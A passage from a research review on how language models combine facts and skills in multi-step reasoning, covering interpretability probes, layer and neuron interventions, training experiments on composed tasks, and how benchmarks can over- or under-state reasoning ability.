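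Late resolution would also explain why thinking mode fixes many composition failures. Once the model has written "Simba", the name enters the first layer as ordinary text, and the model can use all its layers for the second step. Biran and colleagues expect chain-of-thought prompting to be far more effective than back-patching when the only goal is correct answers.

### Repairing a layer

Li, Jiang and colleagues tried to change the model permanently in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (2024). They first looked at how models fail when they have learned both facts. The table gives their error types for Llama 2 7B, based on 200 two-step examples.

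| What the model did | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the intermediate answer | Head of state of the artist ORLAN's country: "France" | 36% |
| Lost the intermediate answer | Nationality of the singer of "I Feel Love": "Italy" instead of the United States | 15% |
| Found the intermediate answer but got the second step wrong | Capital of the country where "Work from Home" originated: "Los Angeles" | 14% |
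| Skipped the intermediate answer | Home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia: "Italy" instead of England | 12% |

The most common error is equivalent to answering "Simba". The last error shows how a shortcut can lead a model to a wrong answer, since Chinaglia was a footballer known as an Italian.

The researchers then erased the intermediate answer from the hidden state, so that the logit lens could no longer detect it. Erasing it between about layers 15 and 20 made the right final answer less likely, while erasing random words had almost no effect. So, at least on average, the models used the intermediate answers that the logit lens detected.

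To find where to intervene, Li and colleagues ran the model on the second step as a separate question, then copied the output of one component at a time into the run on the whole question. In the example, the separate question would be who killed Simba's father. Copying the attention outputs at the last token in layers 18 and 19 raised the probability of the right answer most.

Their repair method, CREME, changes the matrix W that produces the attention output in such a layer. Let k be the input to W when the model reads the whole question, and v its output when the model reads the second step alone. CREME finds a new matrix for which

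Wᵀk = v,

while changing its effect on other inputs as little as possible. After the edit, Llama 2 7B gave the right answer a higher probability than its original wrong answer on 87.5% of the edited questions, up from 59.5%. On reworded versions, the share rose from 35.7% to 52.9%. The starting value of 59.5% looks odd for questions the model had failed. The measure averages the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so it probably isn't equivalent to accuracy.

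This repair doesn't show that the original fault was in layer 18 or 19. The copied output came from a question that named the intermediate answer, so it was a form of oracle help, and it may already have contained the final answer. If a model loses Simba at layer 10, inserting the right information at layer 18 can still make it answer "Scar".

A test with a different second step is more convincing. Li and colleagues edited a model using a question about the nationality of the creator of C. Auguste Dupin, a fictional French detective created by the American writer Edgar Allan Poe. When asked where Dupin's creator died, the model output Paris before the edit and Baltimore, the correct answer, afterwards. An edit that inserted only "United States" would be unlikely to produce Baltimore, so this one probably helped the model use Poe as the intermediate answer. Across such questions, the right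 answer's probability rose by an average of 127% in Llama 2 7B, compared with 1,700% on the questions used for editing. Answers that started with tiny probabilities could account for much of both averages.

### Through the intermediate answer or around it

In Khandelwal and Pavlick's antonym and film-director tasks, Llama 3 (3B) sometimes reached the right answer through the intermediate answer and sometimes without any detectable trace of it. Across their 18 tasks, the share of examples the model failed despite getting every part right ranged from 20% to 100%.

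Part of that gap may come from the prompts, which gave ten examples of inputs and answers but no description of the task, so a model had to work out which two steps to take as well as take them. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction, such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster with model size, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it.

They measured the signal for an intermediate answer by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the logit lens ranks it first, 0.5 if second, and so on. In 82% of the successful examples, the highest value was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so most showed either a clear intermediate step or almost none. Models tended to skip the step when one fixed shift could turn the input's representation into that of the final answer. Differences in how well such a shift fitted each task explained 65% of the variation between tasks in the strength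 of the intermediate signal.

The signal is much less useful for predicting whether the model will be right. Differences in its strength explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy between tasks. When the researchers pooled all tasks, the intermediate answer seemed clearer when the model was right than when it was wrong, but within many tasks it was also clearly present when the model was wrong. They think the pooled difference probably arose because the tasks had different numbers of examples.

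This makes it harder to interpret tests of parts and wholes. A model may answer the whole question correctly without combining the two facts, or it may fail even after finding the intermediate answer. However, the absence of a signal is weaker evidence than its presence, because the logit lens can miss information that a model stores in another form. Khandelwal and Pavlick got broadly similar results with a version of Patchscopes.

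They also tested whether the detected values affect the output. While the model was translating one word's antonym into German, they took the hidden state in which that antonym was most readable. They then inserted this state while the model was translating another word's antonym into Spanish. The Spanish translation of the first word's antonym became more likely, so the state carried that antonym and the model used it. But this increase was only about a fifth as large as the drop for the original correct answer, which suggests that much of the effect was disruption.

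### Making a model answer "Simba"

The company Goodfire demonstrated an intervention on Qwen3-32B using the Lion King question. Removing 18 neurons (single values inside the MLPs) changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 without these neurons, compared with 0.91 when Goodfire removed 18 random neurons from the same layers. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asks how much such a demonstration reveals about how a model combines facts.

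Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions and tested Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B on them. Each model correctly answered at least 19 of the 20 questions for each single step, but only 11 or 12 of the two-step questions. When the models failed, they typically gave the intermediate answer, for example "Denmark" when asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. Li and colleagues also found this error most often, although both studies used small models.

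For chains that a model solved, Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to the values they had when the model answered only the first step, such as who the main character of *The Lion King* is. The models then began their response with the answer to that first step in 26 of 32 cases. Changing 12 random neurons in the same way never switched an answer.

Testing all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons showed that the whole group was rarely necessary. Four neurons were enough to make Qwen prefer "Simba". In 17 of the 28 chains where the full group switched the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch it. So a group of neurons that changes an answer isn't necessarily the only place where the model holds it.

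Inserting values from a different chain also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect came from general disruption, not from anything specific to Simba. In a separate experiment on capitals, setting 12 neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect. The neurons were necessary in some general way, but there was no sign that they carried information about the city in the question.

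Making a successful model answer "Simba" shows one way to produce the common error, but models may make it for a different reason on their own. Yavuz's neuron analysis covered only chains the models had solved. Yavuz also didn't screen the chains for shortcuts, so a model may have reached "Scar" without using Simba.

### Longer chains and larger models

The idea that a model works through the steps in order fits two-step questions better than longer ones. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Patchscopes on GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B with questions of up to four steps. On four-step questions that Llama answered correctly, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate answer at layer 5.6. Two-step questions showed no such reversal.

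Liu and colleagues suggest that a model recalls many related facts at once in its early layers and selects among them in later layers. In their account, it can fail by recalling too little about the later steps or by selecting the wrong facts. They argue that back-patching helps by strengthening the early recall. The success of back-patching therefore doesn't show whether the model originally failed because it completed the first step too late or because it recalled too little about the second.

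In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested large DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning turned off. The models answered every two-step question correctly when the prompt contained the facts under invented names, but only 37% to 64% when they had to recall facts they demonstrably knew. Late resolution could explain the gap, because attention can look up a fact in the prompt from many layers, while a memorised fact may be available in only some of them.

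But having the facts in the prompt isn't always enough. When the prompt described a network, the same models could name a point two connections away only 9% to 40% of the time. That task is harder in one respect, since the model must also exclude points that are directly connected. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens of general text, could not reliably beat guessing on an even simpler task. The prompt gave three people's birth years and, for each of three other people, which of the first three was born in the same year. The model had to give the birth year of one of those other people.

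Some commercial models do better without writing any steps than the older results would suggest. *Recent LLMs Can Do 2-Hop and 3-Hop Latent No-CoT Reasoning* includes questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step and 34% of three-step questions this way. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, better than its successor, Opus 4.5. Outside researchers can't read these models' hidden states, so they can't check whether the models worked out the intermediate answer before reaching the final one.

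## Training skills separately and then combining them

Researchers who test a finished model rarely know what it saw in training. They can't easily tell whether it answered a two-step question correctly from memory, or incorrectly because it never learned one of the facts properly. When researchers train the model themselves, they choose which skills to teach and which combinations to withhold. They can then rule out a missing skill if the model can do both steps but fails a withheld combination, and rule out simple memorisation of the combination if it succeeds. However, these training experiments mostly use small models and artificial tasks.

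### Skills as blocks of input

In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), a skill is a block of 20 learned vectors placed before the word vectors in the model's input. Training changes only these 20 vectors. One block makes the model move the first digit of a number to the end, so 26647378 becomes 66473782. Another makes it swap neighbouring digits, which turns that result into 66747328. A second set of blocks makes it edit short records, for example by shortening a first name to its initial or adding 5 to a total.

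The researchers trained each block with no other new block present. They then put two blocks in front of one input, in the order the model should apply them, so it had nothing to plan. They compared this single call with two calls, in which the model applied the first skill and then received its own output as input for the second.

| Task and model | One call | Two calls |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.4% | 100.0% |
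| Digits, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| Digits, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Digits, Gemma-3-1B | 2.7% | 100.0% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.6% | 100.0% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.1% | 100.0% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 99.0% |

The 88.2% includes a training run in which one block never learned its skill, and without that run the figure is 98.1%. Weak skills therefore explain almost none of the gap. But two calls also give the model more computation and a written copy of the first result, and the study did not test whether a chain of thought within one call would help as much.

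The models could combine some operations in a single call. Before the researchers added the new blocks, the models had learned several digit operations, such as reversing a number, and each new block's training included most of these operations. When the researchers paired a new block with one of these familiar operations, median accuracy was 100% in both orders, so having to do two things at once was not the problem. However, the models had learned the familiar operations differently from the new blocks, and the new blocks had also been trained with them. This comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences.

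Some of the failure came from the position of the blocks. An empty gap of 20 positions between a digit block and its input stopped 63 of 66 blocks from working. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, retraining the blocks with random material inserted in half of the examples made every block work despite such insertions, but median accuracy on pairs was still only 0.3%. For most pairs on the two smaller Qwen models, a second trained block disrupted the first, while a random block of the same length and scale did not. On the other two models, the random block often disrupted the first block too.

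### A partner that does the same job

To get blocks to work together, the researchers retrained each digit block alongside frozen partner blocks, and median accuracy on those pairs rose to 98.0% on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 95.3% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. They then replaced each partner with a block that performed the same operation but came from a separate training run. Every replacement scored at least 90% alone, yet median accuracy on pairs fell to 12.7% and 0.5%, respectively. The retrained blocks had mostly learned to work with particular sets of vectors, and much less with the operation those vectors performed. The researchers thought of this test after seeing earlier results and ran it on only two models with one training method.

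Repairing a pair could also damage a block's original skill. When the researchers adjusted one block using eight examples of the combined task, its median accuracy when used alone dropped to between 1% and 23%. It stayed between 89% and 99% when they also rehearsed the original skill, which doubled the number of examples. With more examples, rehearsal could produce pairs that worked together and kept both skills. But in the one set of blocks tested for transfer, repaired blocks reached 90.4% with the partners used in the repair and 10.4% with a partner that wasn't used.

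These results cover one way of adding skills to small models, on synthetic tasks, so the figures in the table don't measure how well language models combine skills in general. Given written instructions with worked examples instead of blocks, Qwen2.5-7B did about as well in one call as in two on 16 of 18 pairs of edits to different parts of a record. The blocks had failed on all 18. The model could therefore combine many of these edits, and the blocks caused much of the failure.

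### Practising parts or practising wholes

Most developers teach skills by changing the model itself. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues used outcome-based reinforcement learning to train one copy of a model on single operations and another on sequences of them. A single operation might insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, giving [1, 2, 4, 3]. A sequence might then delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, giving [2, 5, 4, 3].

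They describe three levels of structure.

| Level | What the model has to do | Task in the experiment | Added difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-skill chain | Repeat one skill | Many insertions in a row | Staying correct for longer |
| Multi-skill chain | Alternate between skills | Insertions mixed with deletions | Switching skills |
| Branch-merge graph | Work on separate branches and join the results | Split a list repeatedly, summarise each piece and merge the summaries | Finding and combining earlier results |

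He and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the main model and repeated the second level with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested on lengths up to 30. Training on single operations often improved those operations but helped little with sequences. Training on sequences improved sequences considerably and was about as good for single operations as training on them directly. The difference was largest at the third level, where every version of the model was nearly perfect on the separate steps. As whole problems got longer, the accuracy of the version trained on separate steps fell to almost zero. The version trained on whole problems did much better, although its accuracy also fell sharply.

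Both versions had the same number of training steps, but each sequence contains several operations, so the second version got more practice at every skill. This extra practice could account for some of its advantage in the first two levels, but it is a poor explanation for the third, because the model could already do the individual steps.

The benefit of composed training transferred only modestly to problems that required a new operation or that described a familiar one as a story about clinic appointments or space travel.

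### Why low error on the parts may not be enough

He and colleagues explain the difference with a formula. Call a skill together with the input it receives a "situation". Let q(c) be the share of separate training tasks that contain situation c, and let m(c) be the average number of times c comes up in a composed task while everything so far is correct. If C is the largest value of m(c) / q(c), and ε is the error rate on the separate tasks, then

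P(failure on the whole) ≤ C × ε.

If the separate tasks match the steps of the composed task perfectly, C equals the number of steps. With ten steps and an error rate of 1%, the model fails on at most 10% of the composed tasks. If one situation is instead five times as common among the steps of the composed task as among the separate tasks, C is at least 50, and the formula allows failure on half of the composed tasks.

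In their extreme case, a model has to insert the numbers 1 to 10 into a list in order, and it gets every insertion right except the last. It scores 90% when tested on the ten insertions separately, so the product baseline predicts that it will complete the whole list 35% of the time. It never does, because every attempt includes the insertion it can't do.

Switching between skills can raise C because it produces inputs that are rare in separate practice. With branching, the formula gives no guarantee, because the model has to choose which branch to continue when two are ready at once, and no single-step exercise contains that choice. This shows how transfer can fail, but it doesn't prove that unfamiliar situations caused the failures in the experiment, since the formula gives only an upper limit.

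Transfer from composed tasks to their parts is easier to explain. The first step of a composed task is itself a separate task. If the model never corrects a mistake on that step, and the mistake always ruins the result, then the model's error rate on that step can't be higher than its error rate on the whole task.

### A pilot with tool calls

He and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on requests that a model answers by calling software functions. They trained one version on 300 requests that each needed one call, and another on 300 that each needed several, such as looking up the weather in several cities. The first version did poorly on requests that needed several calls, while the second did well on both kinds.

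This is a small test with one small model, and the researchers call it preliminary. The finding also fits their explanation less well than it seems to, because looking up the weather in one city doesn't depend on looking up another's, so mistakes don't carry over from call to call. The model may instead have learned to stop after one call because it was only rewarded for writing one. A workflow in which each call needs the previous result would test their explanation better.

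### Facts the model never saw combined

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* examines the same question in a model's initial training. Karmim, Martí and colleagues invented 100,000 people, each with attributes such as a birthday, a university, a friend and an enemy. They divided these people into two groups, with no friendships or enmities between the groups. Everyone appeared in short biographies that stated facts one at a time. Only people in the first group also appeared in text that combined facts, for instance by giving the birthday of someone's friend. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of the first group and tested them on everyone else.

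A small GPT-2 model trained without any combined text correctly answered 97% of questions about single facts in the second group and about 1% of two-step questions. Larger versions, up to 774 million parameters, did no better on the two-step questions. With the best mixture of combined text, the small model answered 76% of two-step questions about untested people from the first group, but only 1% of those about the second group. A model built like Llama 3 gave similar results. Accuracy on three-step questions stayed at around 1% throughout.

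The form of the combined text also mattered. Text that named the friend gave about 2% when used alone. Text that stated the birthday without naming the friend gave 54% as ordinary sentences and 71% as structured data. Leaving out the name resembles the test, in which the model has to answer without writing the friend's name.

It also raises doubts about the 76%. If the training text already states the birthday of a person's friend, a model can learn that as one more fact about the person, without combining anything. Karmim and colleagues also suspect that the models learned associations specific to each person instead of a general way of combining facts. So the experiment is convincing about the second group, where none of the nine kinds of extra text helped, but less informative about what the first group's models learned. It doesn't show whether ordinary text, which often mentions related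 facts near each other, gives larger models enough exposure.

### Whether teaching the parts teaches the whole

In most experiments, training a model on separate skills was not enough to make it combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but the improvement seldom carried over to problems that needed two of them. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports an exception in a programming task, where models combined skills after reinforcement learning. The paper suggests that programs are easier to assemble from parts than symbolic mathematics is.

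Results look much more positive when researchers teach the parts first and then add some composed tasks. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model to apply single functions to strings of text. Reinforcement learning on some combinations then let it apply combinations it had not been trained on, including longer ones. The ability also carried over to a different task for which the model had learned only the separate skills. Training the model to imitate the same data had none of these effects.

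Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, studied questions that need one fact from memory and another from the prompt, such as "What is the job of the business partner of the magazine's new chief editor?" They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B different kinds of supervised fine-tuning and tested it on these questions.

| Fine-tuning | Familiar sequence of relations | New sequence | Includes a relation never practised |
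|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and prompt questions, separately | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Combined questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |

The model trained by imitation on combined questions (second row) did far better in the first two columns but poorly in the last. Cheng and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning on combined questions to both versions. The version taught the separate skills improved greatly in all three columns, while the other gained almost nothing. A model taught only one of the two skills also generalised poorly. On questions that the first version got wrong both before and after reinforcement learning, its first error moved from 19% of the way through the solution to 72%. It had got better at moving from one source of facts to the other, and its remaining errors were mostly failures to recall a fact near the end.

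This seems to conflict with the results of He and colleagues, whose models learned from composed tasks without first practising the parts. But those models could already insert and delete items to some extent, while Cheng and colleagues used invented facts that no model could have known. A model may need to learn the parts before practice on composed tasks is useful, and it can learn them in earlier training.

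Training on combined skills can also improve performance on combinations that weren't in the training. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained on a number puzzle could solve it using arrangements of steps they had not seen. The models learned arrangements that divide the work evenly before long, lopsided ones, and some of the lopsided ones remained difficult. In *Composition Collapse*, however, training reduced failures much less at depths the model hadn't practised than at those it had.

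Studies disagree more sharply about whether reinforcement learning adds anything new. Cheng and colleagues gave their model up to 512 attempts at each question, and it still solved fewer questions before reinforcement learning than after. They conclude that the training created a new ability. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reach nearly the opposite view from experiments on disguised arithmetic. Some of their problems are easiest to solve by working forwards and others by working backwards from the result. Qwen2.5-1.5B first learned both strategies from examples. With reinforcement learning, it then learned to choose the right strategy for each problem and scored at least 95% on both types. A version that had learned only to work forwards levelled off at about 60% overall and never discovered how to work backwards.

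These findings are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. In both studies, reinforcement learning helped the model make better use of what it had already learned but did not teach it any components it lacked. Whether a reliable new combination of old skills counts as a new ability depends partly on how "ability" is defined.

The failures to transfer in *When Skills Fail to Compose* and in Karmim and colleagues' study are harder to reconcile with the results from Cheng and colleagues and from He and colleagues. The models in the first two studies had to produce the combined answer without writing intermediate results, while those in the other two wrote out their steps. The training methods also differed, so nobody yet knows how much of the difference in transfer comes from writing out the steps.

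### Measuring a repair on the failures it was meant for

A higher score after training doesn't show which failures went away, as the two training runs in OracleLadder illustrate. In *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by finding the composition failures before training the model and retesting it on those same questions afterward.

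Each question requires a model to compare, add or subtract two values from a chart, or two counts of objects in a computer-generated scene. In the direct test, the model sees the image and has to answer immediately. In the extraction test, it only has to report the two values. In the solving test, it is given the values without the image and has to answer the question. Composition failures are the questions a model gets wrong in the direct test despite passing the other two.

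Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, got 393 of 1,077 chart questions wrong in the direct test. For 144 of these, it had failed to extract the values, and for another 91 it had failed to solve the problem from the correct values. The other 158 errors, or 40%, were composition failures. Across four models on charts and two on scenes, composition failures made up 18% to 76% of errors. Rewording the prompts made little difference to how often two of the models failed the direct test after passing both skill tests.

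The researchers then fine-tuned the models on separate training images. One version learned to give only the answer, and another learned to write the two values first. In one chart question, the values are 10.02 and 11.5. The version trained on answers alone gave their difference as 1.32, while the other wrote both values and correctly got 1.48.

| Model and images | Accuracy before training | Trained on answers only | Trained to write values first | Composition failures repaired: answers only | Composition failures repaired: values first |
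|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, charts | 63.5% | 85.1% | 91.7% | 73.0% | 94.3% |
| Molmo2-O-7B, charts | 58.0% | 77.3% | 91.5% | 71.4% | 98.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, charts | 66.6% | 87.7% | 94.0% | 82.4% | 97.5% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5, charts | 61.6% | 72.8% | 86.0% | 58.3% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scenes | 37.5% | 93.7% | 95.4% | 95.3% | 96.8% |
| Molmo2-O-7B, scenes | 32.4% | 87.7% | 92.0% | 93.9% | 95.9% |

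Writing the values first repaired 92.5% to 98.1% of the diagnosed failures, but ordinary training on answers repaired most of the same failures. Writing the values did better by 15 to 34 percentage points on charts, but by only about 2 on scenes, where the training set was much larger. The models also kept 95% to 99% of the answers they had right before.

Checking the diagnosed failures separately is useful because training also made the models better at reading charts. Molmo extracted both values correctly for 75.5% of chart questions before training and wrote them correctly for 88.1% afterwards. Better reading would raise overall accuracy even if the model got no better at combining skills. The diagnosed failures include only questions whose values the model could already extract, so better reading is much less likely to explain improvement on them.

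The models did best when the correct values were in their output before they answered, and two controls show that this order matters. In one, the models wrote a meaningless placeholder before the answer, and in the other they wrote the correct values after it. Both controls scored within about 3 percentage points of training on answers alone, so neither a longer output nor training to write the values was enough on its own.

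A simpler remedy that required no training also worked fairly well. The researchers asked a model for the values in one call, then had it use them to solve the problem in a second. Accuracy on charts rose to between 75% and 91%, which was better than training on answers alone for three of the four models. The procedure also solved every diagnosed composition failure, but the researchers had chosen those questions because the model passed both steps, so success was almost guaranteed and says little about how well the procedure works.

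In the direct test, Wang and colleagues told models not to explain their reasoning or report intermediate values. The 18% to 76% therefore describes models that had to combine what they saw without writing it down, much like the models in *Composition Collapse* that had room for only a few sentences. Wang and colleagues also told untrained models to identify the values first but still output only the answer. Accuracy fell under the standard scoring, partly because of formatting errors. They did not report how many failures would disappear if an untrained model could write out its reasoning in one reply.

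They also tested harder questions, on which the models had to combine three values, look something up in a small table, rank three counts or compare sets of colours. After training on answers alone, Qwen averaged 70.2% on these questions and Molmo 50.5%. After training to write the extracted information first, they averaged 88.8% and 81.5%. Qwen was still weakest at three-value arithmetic, scoring 67.7%. It wrote all three values correctly for 245 of the 291 questions but answered 48 of those wrong. It had been trained to write the values from the chart but not the result of the first calculation, so it still had to do two operations without writing anything in between.

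## What a fair report of reasoning ability needs

Some vision-language models failed chart questions when they had to answer immediately, but solved them in two steps. Whether such a model "can" answer these questions depends on whether "can" means with help, alone at least sometimes, or alone reliably.

### Three claims, three measurements

An evaluator who claims that a model can do a task with help has to say what the help was and compare the results with the same number of new attempts without it. *ChemExplain* (2026), a benchmark of chemical explanations, used this comparison to check its own labels for models' errors. Descriptions of the chemical structure corrected errors labelled as faulty perception, and chemical facts corrected those labelled as missing knowledge. Giving both kinds of help together made little difference to errors in judging which feature mattered most. New attempts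 corrected 14% of these errors without help and 19% with it in one comparison, and 12% and 16% in another. Without the unaided attempts, an evaluator would have credited the help with the full 19%.

To show that a model can do a task alone at least sometimes, the evaluator gives it several attempts at each problem and counts the problems it solves at least once. To measure reliability, the evaluator counts the problems it solves every time. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance that all k succeed is pᵏ. Two models with the same average accuracy can differ on both counts.

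| | Right half the time on every problem | Always right on half the problems, never on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Solved at least once in eight attempts | 99.6% | 50% |
| Solved in all eight attempts | 0.4% | 50% |

The first model would suit a user who can easily check answers and try again, and the second would suit one who can tell in advance which problems it can solve.

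One sound solution shows that a model can solve a problem, while repeated failures only put an upper limit on its success rate. At the usual 95% confidence level, that rate could still be as high as 39% after six straight failures, and about 3% after 100. The success also has to be more than a guess. Eight random guesses at a multiple-choice question with four options include the right answer 90% of the time, so solving such questions at least once in eight attempts is almost no evidence of ability unless someone checks the working.

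### Scores that are too high

A final answer can be right because the model recognised the problem, used a shortcut or made two errors that cancelled out. The choice of problems can also make a model seem more capable than it is. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 papers that introduced benchmarks, gives the example of AIME, an exam taken without a calculator, whose problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A good score on it does not predict how well a model will do with larger numbers.

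A high score on one attempt can also hide unreliability. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%.

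Repetition alone would produce much of this drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time. The difference between the claims is clearer in the weaker models. Among 12 models that Kelly and colleagues single out, the lowest score for getting at least one answer right in a group was 98.5%, while the lowest score for consistency was 18.6%.

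These figures don't show how often models fail easy questions in general, because each group began with a question that at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had failed in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and each question is supposed to test a single ability. The exam is therefore good evidence that current models can be unreliable at things they can do, but it provides little evidence about how well they combine steps.

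### Scores that are too low

A short output limit can make a model look less able than it is. Wang and colleagues chose OracleLadder's 354 problems partly because Qwen3-8B-Base had failed them all with a limit of 4,096 tokens. With eight new attempts at each problem and a limit of 16,384 tokens, it solved 76 of them. Some of those successes probably came from the new attempts rather than the higher limit.

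The prompt can also affect how models rank. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares its model rankings with those from HELM, an older collection of results. HELM's prompts contained worked examples, and the newer paper's did not. On four benchmarks that required an exact written answer, the two sets of rankings had an average correlation of only 0.25, compared with 0.74 on ten others. Only three models appeared in both collections, so the exact correlations mean little, but Desai and colleagues traced the disagreement to how the models formatted their answers.

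Too few attempts can also lead an evaluator to treat a problem as beyond a model. In *Hard or Just Unreached?*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2024, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, on 1,000 problems from GSM8K and 1,000 from MATH. Each model made six attempts at each problem, with some randomness in its word choice. All six attempts failed on 5% to 8% of the GSM8K problems and 29% to 44% of the MATH problems. Developers often label such problems as too hard and leave them out of training.

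The researchers then ran each model six more times without randomness. One run was normal. In the other five, they replaced the model's layer-26 hidden state at the last word of the prompt with a substitute such as zeros, random numbers or a scrambled version of the original. These six runs solved between 10.3% and 22.9% of the problems that the first six attempts had missed.

One problem asks how many ways there are to arrange five blue plates, two red, two green and one orange around a circular table if the green ones can't be adjacent. Qwen2.5-3B got it wrong six times. The normal run without randomness then gave the right answer, 588, and so did the run with random numbers.

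Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the unaltered models could solve all the recovered problems. The normal run alone recovered at most 6% of them, and nobody tested whether 50 or 100 ordinary attempts would have recovered the rest. The altered runs also had little advantage over ordinary ones. When the researchers replaced one ordinary attempt with one altered run, the models solved fewer than two more problems per thousand on average.

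A few recoveries may not be real. In one printed example, Zhou and colleagues' own reading gives two people hourly wages of $11.00 and $10.50, but the reference answer for the difference is $20. The study counts two altered runs that gave $20 as correct. An evaluator can safely report that a model failed a problem six times, but not that it cannot solve it.

### What a reasoning benchmark measures

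*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) says that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the ability itself. Bean and colleagues found that 61% of the benchmarks in their review target a combination of abilities, and they recommend measuring each ability separately. They would also assess how much reading comprehension and logical reasoning each contribute to the difficulty of GSM8K, since its creators attribute that difficulty to both. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers agreed only moderately on how to classify papers.

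Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether those labeled as reasoning tests measure something distinct. The reasoning tests ranked models no more like one another than like tests of knowledge. Assuming one shared ability also predicted the models' answers to individual questions about as well as assuming two separate ones. Reasoning and knowledge may still be different abilities that improve together as developers build better models, and the researchers acknowledge that their analysis doesn't remove the effect of this general improvement. Even then, a high score on a reasoning benchmark would be better evidence that a model is good overall than that it reasons well.

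Separate scores can show differences that a total score does not, even in recent models. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, GPT-6-Astra scored lower than Qwen-3.8-Max at recognising colours. Counting accuracy stayed between 4.6% and 27.5% even as overall scores rose.

Developers can publish such results for their own models. An and colleagues at IBM reported two of the company's Granite models' scores on each skill alongside competitors' scores. When each skill was tested separately, Granite-3.3-8B correctly answered 69% of questions on adding and subtracting durations, 22% on overlapping times and 10% on putting events in order. These scores are more useful than a total, although a separate test can measure a skill poorly, as STaD's test of extracting quantities from text did.

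### When the diagnosis becomes the training target

Publishing the steps of a test makes it possible to train on them. A model could learn to answer a benchmark's sub-questions, or to follow its decompositions, without getting better at new problems. This can happen without anyone cheating because, as Bean and colleagues point out, when many developers try to improve on the same benchmark, they tend to keep the techniques that suit it.

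Diagnostic studies partly encourage this use. An and colleagues recommend generating training data for the combinations of skills that a model fails, and Wang and colleagues suggest that feedback on steps could help most where planning or a single step is the bottleneck. Wang's group has also released all 354 problems with their roadmaps. The group did train with rewards for milestones, but on different problems, so that run doesn't test the danger.

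The closest evidence comes from two studies that trained small models. In one, fine-tuning on single school problems kept raising a model's score on those problems while its score on linked pairs fell. In the other, blocks of learned vectors mostly stopped working together when researchers swapped one for another that did the same job. In both, the score that training targeted improved more than the ability it was meant to measure. Neither study tested the problem directly by training a model on a diagnostic's published steps and then testing it with new ones.

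Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions private and writing programs that generate new ones. Only about a fifth of the questions in Humanity's First Exam are public. Google DeepMind also offers $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. These tasks could replace questions that models have mastered.

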